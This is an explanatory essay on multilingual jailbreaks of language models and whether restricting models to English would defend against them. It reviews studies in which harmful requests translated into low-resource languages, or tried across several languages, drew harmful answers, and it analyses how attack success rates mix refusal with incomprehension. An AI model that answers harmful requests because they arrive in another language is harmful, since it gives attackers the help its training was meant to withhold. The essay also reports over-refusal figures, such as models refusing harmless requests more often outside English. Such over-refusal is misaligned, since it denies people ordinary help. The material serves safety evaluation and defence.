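# Limiting a language model to English as a defence against jailbreaks, and what it costs in helpfulness

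## Why a request in another language can get past a model's refusals

Developers train large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots, to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud or violence. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse. In 2023 researchers found that one of the simplest jailbreaks was to ask in another language. This worked because developers had trained their models to refuse mostly in English, although the models understood many other languages. One possible defence is to limit the model to English, so that it either doesn't answer requests in other languages or answers them only after they have been translated into English. Whether this can work, and how much less helpful it makes the model for people who would rather not write in English, depends on how a model learns languages and how it learns to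 refuse.

### Pretraining and safety training

A language model learns its languages during pretraining, the first stage of its training. It works through an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a word. The training procedure compares each prediction with the actual text and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right fragment slightly more likely. Nobody teaches the model Swahili or Thai separately. If the text contains Swahili, the model gets better at predicting Swahili, and a model that predicts a language well enough can usually follow a question in it.

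How well it does so depends largely on the amount of text available in the language. Languages with a lot of text for training models are called high-resource, and those with little are called low-resource. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) classify languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the usual pretraining text. A language with more than 1 per cent of the archive is high-resource, one with less than 0.1 per cent is low-resource, and anything between is medium-resource. The classification ignores the number of speakers, so Bengali is low-resource even though they put its native speakers at 285 million.

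A model can therefore work in many more languages than its developer officially supports. Meta pretrained its Llama 4 models on 200 languages. NVIDIA's documentation page for one of them, *llama-4-scout-17b-16e-instruct*, lists 12 supported languages and treats use in any other as out of scope unless a developer adapts the model and takes responsibility for its safety. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports tests by a group of government institutes on two models in ten languages. One of the models officially supports only English, though it can use other languages.

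Models learn to refuse in the later stages of training, known together as post-training. A freshly pretrained model continues text and has no particular tendency to decline anything. The developer trains it further on a much smaller set of examples that pair ordinary requests with good answers and harmful requests with refusals. Preference training often follows, in which people or another model compare candidate answers to the same request, and the training makes answers like the preferred one more likely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the same order, with pretraining followed by post-training to make the model an assistant that acts on a written set of values. It adds that Claude typically replies in the user's language and that quality varies by language.

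Post-training covers fewer languages than pretraining mainly because of where the data come from. Pretraining uses text that already exists, in whatever languages people wrote it, but post-training examples have to be made by people who know the language and can judge what counts as harm in it. *Translating Safety* (Peppin, Fadaee and colleagues, 2024), a policy primer from the AI company Cohere, describes post-training datasets as almost entirely English. Machine translation only partly fills the gap. The primer warns that a harmful request can lose its harmful sense in translation or turn into nonsense, which makes it poor material for testing a model and presumably for training one.

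Developers' reports show the same imbalance. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) covers 24 top-ranked models with published system reports. Twenty of them supported many languages, but only five had reports that described safety training and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out bad behaviour before release) in several languages. Developers may do more than they report, so five is a minimum.

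### Ability that outruns safety training

Translating a request can get past a model's refusals only if refusals learned in English don't carry over fully to the other language. Some early reports from developers suggested that safety training does generalise across languages. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) advised caution about how far it generalises, and gave a general argument in which translation is one of many examples.

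"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" (Wei et al., 2023) traces jailbreaks to two causes. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to be safe, and a request can bring these aims into conflict so that the model follows the instruction. The second cause, mismatched generalization, is the one relevant to requests in other languages. Pretraining uses a larger and more varied body of data than safety training does, so the model has abilities that safety training didn't cover. If the model can handle an input that resembles nothing in its safety training, it responds without regard to safety, because its ability to answer extends to that input but its tendency to refuse does not.

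"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" argues that making a model bigger does not fix this problem, because scale adds new abilities that safety training must also cover. In the paper's tests, some jailbreaks that worked on GPT-4 failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker OpenAI model, because the weaker model could not understand them.

Wei and colleagues conclude that a safe model may need "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect. They have in mind improving the safeguards, but a model can also reach parity by being less capable, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did by accident. A developer can therefore either extend safety training to every language the model can use, or restrict the model to the languages that safety training already covers. Limiting a model to English is the most drastic form of the second remedy.

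Limiting a model to English wouldn't prevent jailbreaks that exploit its competing objectives, because those can also be written in English.

### The measurements of 2023

*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) reported that GPT-4 engaged with fewer than 1 per cent of a set of harmful requests in English, but with 79 per cent of them in at least one of several low-resource languages.

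Deng and colleagues ran a broader test with a multilingual set of harmful requests they named MultiJail. They started with 315 requests in English, 15 from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 300 from Anthropic's red-teaming data. Native speakers translated each one into three high-resource languages (Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese), three medium-resource languages (Arabic, Korean and Thai) and three low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese). The researchers put all 3,150 versions to ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) and GPT-4, translated the answers into English, and had GPT-4 label them safe, unsafe or invalid (irrelevant or incoherent). GPT-4's labels had closely matched those of human judges on a smaller trial set.

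The table gives what later work usually calls the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that receive a harmful answer.

| Model | English | High-resource (without English) | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.63% | 4.34% | 11.32% | 14.92% |
| GPT-4 | 0.95% | 3.60% | 4.13% | 10.16% |

For both models, a request in a low-resource language was about three times as likely to draw a harmful answer as one in a high-resource language other than English. But rates varied widely within the low-resource group. ChatGPT's rate in Bengali was 28.25 per cent, which leaves an average of about 8 per cent for Swahili and Javanese, lower than the rate for the medium-resource group. The amount of web text in a language is a rough guide to how well refusals hold, and individual languages can differ greatly from the overall pattern.

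These were plain translations with no trick added, so a Bengali speaker who meant no harm could have received the same answers. An attacker can also try several languages and use whichever works. When Deng and colleagues counted a request as answered if it drew a harmful response in any of the languages, the rate rose to 44.76 per cent for ChatGPT and 27.30 per cent for GPT-4. Against an attacker, a model is about as safe as its weakest language for that request, which is the best reason for limiting it to fewer languages.

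They also repeated the test with a well-known English jailbreak attached to every request. ChatGPT's attack success rate was 72.06 per cent in English and averaged 80.92 per cent in the other nine languages; for GPT-4 the figures were 28.25 and 40.71 per cent. Attacks succeeded more often in the other languages, but most of the risk was already present in English, where limiting the model's languages could not have reduced it.

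All of this concerns models from 2023, which their makers have since replaced, and later measurements differ. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that 22 of 61 model configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages.

Deng and colleagues extended the safety training to other languages. They had ChatGPT generate 50 English examples from a few seed examples, some of them refusals and the rest ordinary answers, and translate all 50 into the nine other languages. Training ChatGPT on the resulting 500 examples cut its average attack success rate outside English from 10.19 to 3.95 per cent. As they raised the share of refusals, though, the model did worse on general tests of language understanding, perhaps because the refusals were so curt. Peppin and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in Aya 101, a Cohere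 model whose makers translated refusal examples into 101 languages. Harmful answers to adversarial requests fell by 78 to 89 per cent, but the general quality of the model's output fell too. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) applies this kind of training to two Llama 3.1 models in 12 languages. Such training has drawbacks, which is part of the appeal of limiting a model to fewer languages instead.

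### Four ways to limit a model to English

The most literal way to limit a model to English is to remove its other languages. A developer could filter them from the pretraining text or try unlearning, which is further training meant to remove specific knowledge or an ability. If either method worked, a harmful request in Swahili would fail because the model couldn't understand it.

A language gate is a filter placed in front of the model, which is itself unchanged. The filter identifies the language of each request and blocks any that isn't on an allowed list, which here contains only English. It needs a rule for code-switching, the mixing of two or more languages in one text, which is an everyday habit among people who speak several.

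A translate-first pipeline translates the user's request into English, has the model answer the English version, and translates the answer back. This is meant to make refusals learned in English work whatever language the user wrote in.

The remaining way is to let the model read the original request and require English afterwards. Many current models write a reasoning trace, in which they work through a problem before answering. A developer can require English in the trace, the final answer, or both. English-forced processing means any set-up in which a non-English request is translated into English, reasoned about in English or answered in English, including the translate-first pipeline. The ordinary alternative, direct inference, is to give the model the request in its original language.

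A developer can supplement any of these with a guard model, a separate model that judges whether a request, an answer or an action is safe. The argument about parity applies here too. Wei and colleagues point out that a filter less capable than the model behind it may fail to detect a threat that the model can interpret.

Each of the four measures has to be judged by whether it stops harmful help and how it affects people who want nothing harmful. A low attack success rate is the obvious sign of the first, but the rate can also be low because of incomprehension, meaning that a response is harmless only because the model did not understand the request or could not carry it out. That protection may vanish as soon as the model improves or the user rephrases. People with harmless requests may get worse answers, no answer, or a refusal, which is called an over-refusal. Llama 2, an older Meta model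 that Deng and colleagues also tested, had the lowest rate of harmful answers among the three open models they tried, but it also gave far more invalid answers, and its preference for replying in English made it less usable for people who did not speak English.

### One harmless request in Swahili

Suppose a farmer in Tanzania types *Ni dawa gani inafaa kuhifadhi mahindi?* ("Which *dawa* is suitable for storing maize?"). *Dawa* is the everyday Swahili word for medicine, and it also covers chemical preparations such as the insecticide people put on stored grain. Under direct inference, the model reads the Swahili, takes *dawa* in the second sense because the question is about maize, and replies in Swahili, perhaps less fluently than it would in English.

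If the developer has removed Swahili from the model, the farmer gets a confused reply or an apology in English. If the removal was incomplete, the result may be worse, since the model might recognize only *mahindi* and give confident advice about something else. With a language gate, the farmer at least sees a clear notice that the service accepts only English, and can give up or find a translator.

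In a translate-first pipeline, the answer depends on how one word is translated. If the translator writes "insecticide" or "treatment", the English answer is probably sound, and the farmer receives it in Swahili without noticing the translation. If it writes "drug", the model gets an odd question about drugs and maize, and may answer the wrong question or refuse. The model cannot check the Swahili because it receives only the English.

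A model that reads the farmer's message in Swahili and uses English only for its reasoning can still refer to the original wording. It can note in its reasoning that *dawa* here means a grain protectant and then reply in Swahili, so the farmer loses little or nothing. If the developer also requires the answer to be in English, the farmer may be unable to read it, even if the advice is excellent.

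With a careful translator, the maize question is almost language-independent. A system can translate it into English, answer it and translate the answer back with little loss to the user. If the same farmer asks for help wording a Swahili wedding speech, the farmer wants the Swahili itself, and translating through English can easily spoil it.

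## Whether models still refuse less in other languages, and whether not understanding protects them

A model given a harmful request may refuse it, help with it or fail to understand it, and an attack success rate counts both refusing and not understanding as failed attacks. This makes it harder to decide whether to limit a model to English, because removing a language relies on the model not understanding requests in it, while translating requests into English relies on the model refusing more reliably in English than in the original language.

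### Why a weak model can look safe

Call c the share of harmful requests that a model understands well enough to act on, and r the share of those that it refuses. Then:

attack success rate = c × (1 − r)

A weak model might be able to act on half the harmful requests it gets in some language, and refuse 60 per cent of those. Its attack success rate would be 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 per cent. If the developer improves its grasp of the language until it can act on 95 per cent of the requests, but leaves its safety training alone, the rate rises to 38 per cent, even though the model still refuses 60 per cent of the requests it can act on. If the developer also trains it to refuse 95 per cent of those requests, the rate drops below 5 per cent, and this protection will last as the model's command of the language improves further.

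Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, found that GPT-4 gave harmful answers to harmful requests more often in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. It also gave more irrelevant answers. About 80 per cent of its responses were relevant in low-resource languages, compared with almost 100 per cent in high-resource languages. So c fell by about a fifth, but r fell by more than enough to outweigh the protection this gave. GPT-4 would presumably have given harmful answers to some of the remaining requests too, had it understood them.

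Shen and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by training a model on translated examples of good and bad answers. In high-resource languages this reduced harmful answers and made the model better at following instructions, but in low-resource languages it did little or nothing. They attribute both weaknesses to the shortage of low-resource text in pretraining. Translated refusals worked better for Deng and colleagues and for Peppin and colleagues, perhaps because their models were already better at the languages concerned.

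### Models that barely know the language

A high refusal rate in Hausa, a major West African language, can be a misleading measure of safety. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), the untuned model refused all 500 harmful requests in Hausa, but a judge model rated 96.2 per cent of those refusals as low quality and 0.4 per cent as high quality. The untuned model was also unhelpful on 74.4 per cent of harmless Hausa requests. The researchers conclude that its safety was largely a by-product of weak Hausa, since a model that can't reliably write a language is unlikely to write anything harmful in it.

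*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) gave six models 400 requests in each of English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, and had people label the models' comprehension directly. Most of the models refused less and gave more harmful help outside English. Where comprehension was low, though, apparent safety was largely a failure to engage with the request. In Yoruba, comprehension limited the models' engagement more than safety policy did.

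The same inability can also make a model look less safe than it is. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026), Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-14B complied with 4.9 per cent of harmful requests in English, 24.7 per cent in Belarusian, 61.5 per cent in Yoruba, 87.9 per cent in Bashkir and 92.0 per cent in Tajik. A guard model labelled the responses. The compliance rate does not measure how many answers would have been useful to the person asking, and a rambling reply in Tajik may be neither a refusal nor help. The same weakness could therefore explain part of both the perfect refusal score in Hausa and the high compliance rate in Tajik, with one study counting poor replies as refusals and the other counting them as compliance.

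*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, with 100 harmful requests in English and five other languages. It then set aside the requests for copyrighted song lyrics because they measured only the model's ability. The model reproduced English lyrics on request but couldn't do so in Yoruba because it couldn't write fluent Yoruba lyrics at all. On the remaining 75 requests, the model gave no unsafe answers in English and 35 in 375 attempts (9.3 per cent) in the other languages, with Swahili and Bengali highest at 10.7 per cent. Its command of those languages was too poor for song lyrics, but it could still give harmful answers in them.

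*TukaBench* (2026), a set of tests in African languages, avoids much of this confusion by separately reporting refusal, harmful help and "deflection", which covers failures to understand the request and answers that miss the point. Switching to an African language mainly increased deflection and had less effect on the attack success rate. Models deflected far more often in Amharic than in Hausa, a language with a similar amount of text, but did not give harmful answers more often. Requests adapted to local culture exposed more safety failures than direct translations did, so tests built only from translated English requests may understate the risk from people who write in the language themselves.

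### Sixty-one configurations in ten languages

Zhang and colleagues tried to separate the causes that an attack success rate combines. They put the MultiJail requests, in all ten languages, to 16 commercial models from five families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. They ran most models at four settings of randomness, giving 61 configurations, and had each configuration answer every request ten times, which produced 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 graded the responses from 1 for a full violation to 5 for a clear refusal, with 0 for irrelevant or incoherent text. The researchers counted 4 and 5 as safe and excluded the zeros, which together with missing responses made up 0.7 per cent of the data. Two human evaluators checked 300 responses and agreed with GPT-5.2 on whether they were safe 93.2 and 96.6 per cent of the time.

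Their analysis borrows from educational testing, where a pupil's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the pupil's ability and the question's difficulty. Here the pupil is a model configuration, the question is a harmful request, and a correct answer is a safe one:

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The symbols have these meanings:

- θ (theta) is the configuration's general ability to respond safely.
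- δ (delta) adjusts that ability for one language, and is negative if the configuration is less safe in that language than in English.
- β (beta) is how hard the request is to handle safely in English.
- γ (gamma) is the extra difficulty that a language adds for every configuration and every request.
- τ (tau) is any further difficulty that one particular request has in one particular language.
- α (alpha) sets how sharply a request separates safer configurations from less safe ones.
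- σ (sigma) is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50 per cent, and large positive numbers come close to 100 per cent.

In English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition. They are difficult to estimate in other languages because a language that is hard in general looks much like one in which many separate requests happen to be hard. So the researchers chose 40 requests whose difficulty changed little between languages and used them to set the scale.

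Suppose a configuration with the study's average θ of 0.92 receives a request with β = 0 and the average α of 2.72. In English, the probability of a safe response is σ(2.72 × 0.92), or about 92 per cent. The table adds the effects of another language one at a time. It uses the study's average δ outside English and the median size of the τ effect. The value of 0.2 for γ is only an illustration.

| Effects included | Ability minus difficulty | Chance of a safe response |
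|---|---|---|
| English | 0.92 | 92% |
| The configuration is weaker in the language (δ = −0.26) | 0.66 | 86% |
| The language is harder for every configuration (γ = 0.2) | 0.46 | 78% |
| This request is harder in this language (τ = 0.46) | 0 | 50% |

Together, three modest handicaps reduce a fairly reliable refusal to about a 50% chance of refusal. They also need different fixes. A developer could address a negative δ with more safety training in that language, while a large τ might only mean that the test request was badly translated.

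Mistranslation caused some of the extreme values. In one case it turned a request about theft into an innocent question, and the share of responses graded safe in Bengali fell to 43 per cent. Native speakers rated 945 translated requests in Chinese, Thai and Bengali and found noticeable problems in 11 per cent of them. But across the whole data set, translation quality explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in τ. Some of the English originals were also a problem. When GPT-5.2 rated all 315 for ambiguity, 45 looked mostly harmless, so refusing those should count for little.

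The results by family do not support a general rule that models refuse less in low-resource languages.

| Family | Attack success rate across configurations | Configurations most vulnerable in English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 4.2–6.6% | 0 of 12 |
| Claude | 2.3–4.4% | 2 of 5 |
| Gemini | 3.5–11.8% | 0 of 24 |
| Grok | 5.3–28.1% | 16 of 16 |
| DeepSeek | 2.9–3.0% | 4 of 4 |

Changing a model's randomness setting hardly changes its safety, so the 22 configurations that did worst in English aren't independent evidence. With one setting per model, 6 of 16 models did worst in English. On a second set of requests, XSafety, 22 of 53 configurations again did worst in English, this time including eight GPT configurations. On MultiJail, GPT models often had their highest attack success rate in Swahili or Javanese, so whether English is less safe than other languages can depend on the requests as well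 as the model.

The reversal was large in Grok, where the attack success rate averaged 22.0 per cent in English and 12.3 per cent in Bengali. Grok models that answered without a reasoning trace had rates of 35.4 per cent in English and 18.8 per cent in Bengali, while those that reasoned first had rates of 10.0 and 6.8 per cent. The models without reasoning had an average θ of −0.36, far below the other models, so their high rate in English reflected a general weakness in refusing. For such a model, translating requests into English first would put them in the language in which it is most likely to give harmful help.

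Zhang and colleagues have no explanation for this. MultiJail was built from English requests, which may work best in English, but XSafety was built differently and gave a similar result.

### Checking Grok for incomprehension

The formula doesn't distinguish refusing a prompt from failing to understand it. If a model replies that it can't read Javanese, the reply is harmless and raises the model's δ for Javanese as a refusal would. Grok's better record outside English could therefore have come from not understanding the prompts, so Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini look for responses that showed a failure to understand the language.

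It found very few. The rate was 2.2 per cent across Javanese, Swahili and Bengali (about 4.0 per cent in Javanese, 1.8 in Swahili and 0.7 in Bengali). The checker also flagged 0.6 per cent of responses to English requests, most of which must be mistakes, so the Bengali figure is barely above the checker's error rate. Removing the flagged responses raised Grok's attack success rate from 15.4 to 16.1 per cent in Javanese and by less in the other languages. The English rate was still at least six percentage points higher than any of them. The researchers also read 300 pairs of responses from the configurations that did worst in English. Typically the model had complied in detail in English and given a short refusal in the low-resource language.

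That settles whether Grok could read the requests, but not whether it could always do what they asked, because GPT-4.1 mini was instructed to count any response that engaged with the content as genuine. A vague or mistaken answer from a model that understood the question would therefore count as genuine. If the answer's content was harmless, GPT-5.2 might have graded it as safe, and the 2.2 per cent would not include it.

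The average rates don't show one sign of weakness in low-resource languages. When given the same request ten times, models were more likely to refuse sometimes and help at other times in these languages. A person who keeps asking therefore has a better chance of getting help than one who asks once.

### The same requests in twelve languages

Small models fail in more than one way outside English. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on matched items in English and 11 other languages, including French, Spanish, Chinese, Thai, Persian and Bengali. They used GPT-5-mini to translate seven English test sets, and excluded the 1.2 per cent of checked items whose content had stayed in English. Another model rated 99.6 per cent of the translations it assessed as preserving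 the relevant meaning. Large differences in meaning between the questions are therefore unlikely to explain the main results, though a model's judgement is weaker evidence than a bilingual reader's.

One of the test sets, XSTest, mixes harmless requests that sound dangerous with similar requests that really are unsafe. Llama refused 97.5 per cent of the unsafe requests in English but only 69.5 per cent in Turkish. Qwen refused more of the harmless requests outside English, with the rate at least doubling from 6.4 per cent in English to between 13.0 and 23.7 per cent in the other 11 languages. Both results would make sense if the models were worse outside English at telling a dangerous request from one that merely sounds dangerous, and if Llama tended to answer unclear requests while Qwen tended to refuse them.

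Refusals of long role-play requests rose in several languages, which Al Sahili and colleagues attribute to weaker competence. A model that has lost track of a long scenario may default to refusing it. Even an explicit refusal can therefore result partly from incomprehension, so the division between c and r at the start of this section is a simplification.

The mathematics scores measure competence on harmless tasks. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, accuracy fell by as much as 20 percentage points for Llama and 15 for Qwen in lower-resource languages. Truncation may exaggerate the fall, because an answer cut off before it gives a result counts as wrong, and many languages need more tokens than English for the same content. The refusal figures depend on an automatic judge, which may make more mistakes in some languages than in others. Only a large judge error could produce a 28-point drop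 in Turkish, but the smaller differences between languages deserve less confidence.

*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a broader comparison covering 59 languages, also found that whether English is safer depends on the model. Olmo, Gemma and two Apertus models, all open, gave harmful answers to translated requests 2.4 to 4.4 times as often as to the English originals. Llama gave harmful answers most often in English, contrary to what Al Sahili and colleagues found with Llama-3.1-8B. Differences in the requests or in the version of Llama could explain the disagreement, and either would be a reason to distrust general claims about how Llama behaves across languages.

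That comparison also pairs each harmful request with a similar harmless one. The stricter models wrongly refused harmless requests too. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, refused between 32 and 45 per cent of them. Qwen3.5-27B had a low attack success rate on one set of requests without this over-refusal. A fairly small model can therefore refuse well in many languages, although few of the models tested did.

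### The 79-language study and the problem of conditioning

The largest recent survey by number of languages suggests that the problem is much worse. *Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. To avoid blaming translation for requests that already got unsafe answers in English, it included only requests that a model had answered safely in English, and measured how often the translated version got an unsafe answer. These "bypass rates" averaged between 21.9 and 44.4 per cent.

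A rate calculated this way can be well above zero even when a model is equally safe in both languages, because models do not give the same answer every time. Suppose a model fails on 10 per cent of requests in English and 10 per cent in Swahili, and the failures are independent. Out of 1,000 requests, it answers 900 safely in English and fails on 90 of those in Swahili, which gives a bypass rate of 10 per cent. It also fails in English on 90 of the 900 requests it answers safely in Swahili, so one could just as well report that translating into English "bypasses" the Swahili safeguards.

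Some requests are harder to refuse than others, so real failures are not independent, but this only reduces the problem without removing it. If half the requests never get an unsafe answer and the other half get one 20 per cent of the time in either language, the overall failure rate is again 10 per cent in both. The bypass rate is 8.9 per cent, even though there is still no difference between the languages.

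To test for a difference between languages, a researcher could ask each request in English a second time, measure how often a safe answer turns unsafe without translation, and subtract that rate from the bypass rate. Alternatively, the researcher could count changes in both directions, since a bypass rate includes only changes from safe to unsafe. The rise in a model's unsafe rate equals the share of requests that go from safe to unsafe minus the share that go from unsafe to safe.

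Migone's metric excludes requests that already got unsafe answers in English, which the abstract describes as separating translation bypass from existing unsafety. But this doesn't distinguish a language effect from an answer that would have changed on a second try, and the abstract gives no baseline from repeated English answers. The abstract also reports that nine of the ten models changed rank when the study estimated the same quantity from the same responses using three different ways of conditioning. The bypass rates are therefore a poor guide to which model is safer.

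Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) reports how much the rate of unsafe responses rose from English to low-resource languages. Welo Data sells multilingual evaluation and employs Migone, and it appears to be describing the same experiment, with ten models, 78 low-resource languages and more than 210,000 responses. The rate rose by 20 to 25 percentage points for the worst-affected group of models, by about 15 or by 6 to 9 for others, and by less than 6 for a group that was unsafe in every language.

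If these are the same responses, even the models whose unsafe rate rose by less than 6 points had bypass rates of at least 21.9 per cent. Unless those models had already failed on more than 72 per cent of the English requests, some answers must also have changed from unsafe to safe. Such changes probably offset a good part of the bypass rate. The rises of 20 to 25 points in other models are much harder to explain away, so the study gives evidence of a real gap, though it is smaller than the headline rates suggest and much larger in some models than in others.

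Differences in translation quality make it harder to compare languages. Welo Data found that the odds of an unsafe answer were 60 to 90 per cent higher in the Niger-Congo and Nilo-Saharan families, which include many African languages, than in low-resource Indo-European languages. Migone acknowledges that the ordering of language families shared across models is confounded with "translation degeneracy", or breakdowns in the translated text, though differences between models in that ordering survived every control in the study. Welo Data's automatic grader also had only two labels, safe and unsafe, which don't distinguish refusals from incomprehension among the safe responses.

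### When the model has to act

In most of these tests, the model produces text. An agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out a task, has more chances to fail because it must choose the right tool and complete several steps. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) tested three models as agents in English and six other languages, including Urdu and Telugu, and found that success on harmful tasks did not consistently rise in lower-resource languages.

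The formula for attack success suggests one way to reconcile this with the results for chatbots. If an agent refuses less in Telugu but also makes more mistakes in the task, the two effects can cancel out. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) offers some support for this. It tested ten models in seven languages, measuring separately whether a model agreed to use a tool for a harmful request and whether its final answer was harmful. On average, the models agreed to use the tool more often when the request was not in English. But among models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), the final answers were less harmful when requests were translated, which coincided with poorer understanding and failure to complete the task.

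So a small agent may refuse less often in another language and also be less able to help. But the models that Talokar and colleagues used, which included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, may refuse about equally well in every language they tested.

### How much protection is left

Poor comprehension still prevents small models from giving a good deal of harmful help in the languages they handle worst, but it also makes them nearly useless to everyone who writes in those languages, as the unhelpful answers in Hausa showed. This protection weakens long before a model becomes fluent. Llama-3.1-8B could use Swahili and Bengali well enough to give harmful answers, but its ability to refuse harmful requests lagged behind.

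Stronger commercial models get very little protection from failing to understand a language with tens of millions of speakers. Based on the Grok figures, this protection applies to a few per cent of requests at most. The models may still get some protection from being unable to do difficult tasks well in that language, but none of these studies measures this properly for large models. Better language skills don't necessarily make a model less safe. In every language tested in *TukaBench*, GPT-5.2 had both less deflection and a lower attack success rate than the older GPT-4o, so it was better at understanding requests and at refusing harmful ones.

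That improvement may not reach every language. Safety training outside English was still rare in 2026 and limited to a few high-resource languages, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). The Forum is an industry body, so this is close to an admission by the developers.

Some of the apparent progress may also be due to bad translation. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) reports that simply translating harmful requests no longer works well against the commercial models it covers, but attributes the lower success rates in isiXhosa and isiZulu to poor machine translation rather than stronger safeguards. Poor translation doesn't stop an attacker who speaks isiZulu, and it will become less of an obstacle to other attackers as translation tools improve.

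## Whether a model can be made unable to use other languages

To give a capable model the protection that a weak model gets from not understanding a language, a developer would have to remove the capable model's ability to use languages other than English and make sure that ability did not return.

### Permission, writing and reading

Suppose a developer wants a model that can't use Swahili. Telling it to reply only in English restricts what it may do but doesn't remove its ability to use Swahili. Further training might leave it unable to write Swahili, so that it produces English or nonsense however the user asks. But it might still read Swahili well, and reading matters more for safety. Someone who asks for harmful help in Swahili can usually make do with an answer in English, so the training stops the request only if the model can no longer understand Swahili.

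Models can often understand questions in a language better than they can answer in it. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, trained models on mostly invented facts in one language and measured how much this raised the probability the models gave to the correct answer. The rise averaged 0.82 when the question and answer were both in the training language, 0.47 when only the question was in another language, and 0.09 when both were in the other language. Names that look alike in both languages may account for some of the 0.47, but the gap between 0.47 and 0.09 suggests that a model can often understand a question in a language even when it can't give the answer in that language.

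If a model stops writing French, that is weak evidence that it has stopped understanding French. A better test would ask the model questions in French and accept correct answers in English.

### Keeping other languages out of the training text

The simplest way to keep a model from learning Swahili is to leave Swahili out of its training data. Filters can remove most of the non-English text from a very large collection, but the tiny share they miss is still a lot of text.

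Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, examined six collections of text commonly used to train English models, including Wikipedia, news articles and a large web crawl called C4. They used a language-identification program to find lines that weren't in English (for C4, in a sample of 50 million documents) and counted the tokens, meaning words or fragments of words, in those lines. They estimated that each collection contained between 300,000 and 406 million such tokens. These were a small share of the training text, 0.78 per cent for the model RoBERTa and 0.22 per cent for T5. T5 was trained on C4, which had already been filtered to exclude other languages.

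They then read 200 of the flagged lines from each collection. Most were entirely in another language. Others mixed languages, for example in foreign dialogue within an English text, or gave a foreign phrase with its English translation. A filter that judges whole pages will let many of these lines through, because the rest of the page is English. The program also flagged some English lines as foreign. In a collection of stories, 55 of the 200 flagged lines were English, many of them snippets of dialogue. Wrongly flagged lines were often in non-standard English, so a developer who tightens the filter to catch more foreign text will probably also lose more dialect English.

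English models trained with these small amounts of foreign text had measurable ability in other languages. Blevins and Zettlemoyer tested them in more than 50 languages, and the tests included labelling each word in a sentence as a noun, verb and so on. T5 did better at this in German and Portuguese than a model deliberately trained on many languages. RoBERTa's accuracy in a language correlated with the amount of that language in its training text (between 0.51 and 0.67, depending on the test), and similarity to English predicted it less well. Labelling nouns is much easier than understanding a request. They also didn't retrain any model on text known to be purely English, so the link between leaked text and ability is only a correlation, though an expected one.

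Their collections are small by current standards. The table shows what several levels of contamination would amount to in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, a realistic size for a large recent model.

| Share of text not in English | Tokens not in English |
|---|---|
| 0.78% (as for RoBERTa) | 117 billion |
| 0.22% (as for T5) | 33 billion |
| 0.01% | 1.5 billion |
| 0.000002% | 300,000 |

To match the cleanest of the old collections, which had 300,000 foreign tokens, a filter would have to let through no more than one foreign token per 50 million tokens of text. A classifier that is wrong about a quarter of the lines it flags in a story collection is not close to that accurate.

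The leaked text is spread very unevenly across languages. The largest language after English made up 0.15 per cent of RoBERTa's training text, and that same share of the larger corpus would be 22.5 billion tokens. A language that made up one millionth of the larger corpus would have only 15 million. So filtering should work best against low-resource languages, where refusals have often been weakest, and worst against languages such as Spanish and French. But language-identification programs are also least reliable for low-resource languages. Nobody knows how few tokens a large model needs before it can follow a simple request, especially in a language closely related to one it knows.

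### Separately trained models that end up alike

A model trained only on English may also have already learned part of what it needs to learn other languages. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, August 2026) compared small models that had each learned a single language from separate text. An audit found at most 0.1 per cent English in the non-English training text used for the main analysis.

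Each layer of a model (one stage of its computation) represents a sentence as a long list of numbers. The researchers gave translations of the same sentences to pairs of models and tested whether sentences with similar representations in one model also had similar representations in the other. A score of 1 means that the two patterns of similarity match perfectly. Across 36 pairs of languages the score averaged 0.78, compared with 0.17 when the researchers shuffled the sentences so that translations were no longer paired. The score was higher for related languages (0.82 for English and German) than for distant ones (0.64 for Chinese and Arabic), and it rose with the amount of training text. The patterns in the Swahili and Amharic models also resembled those in the English model.

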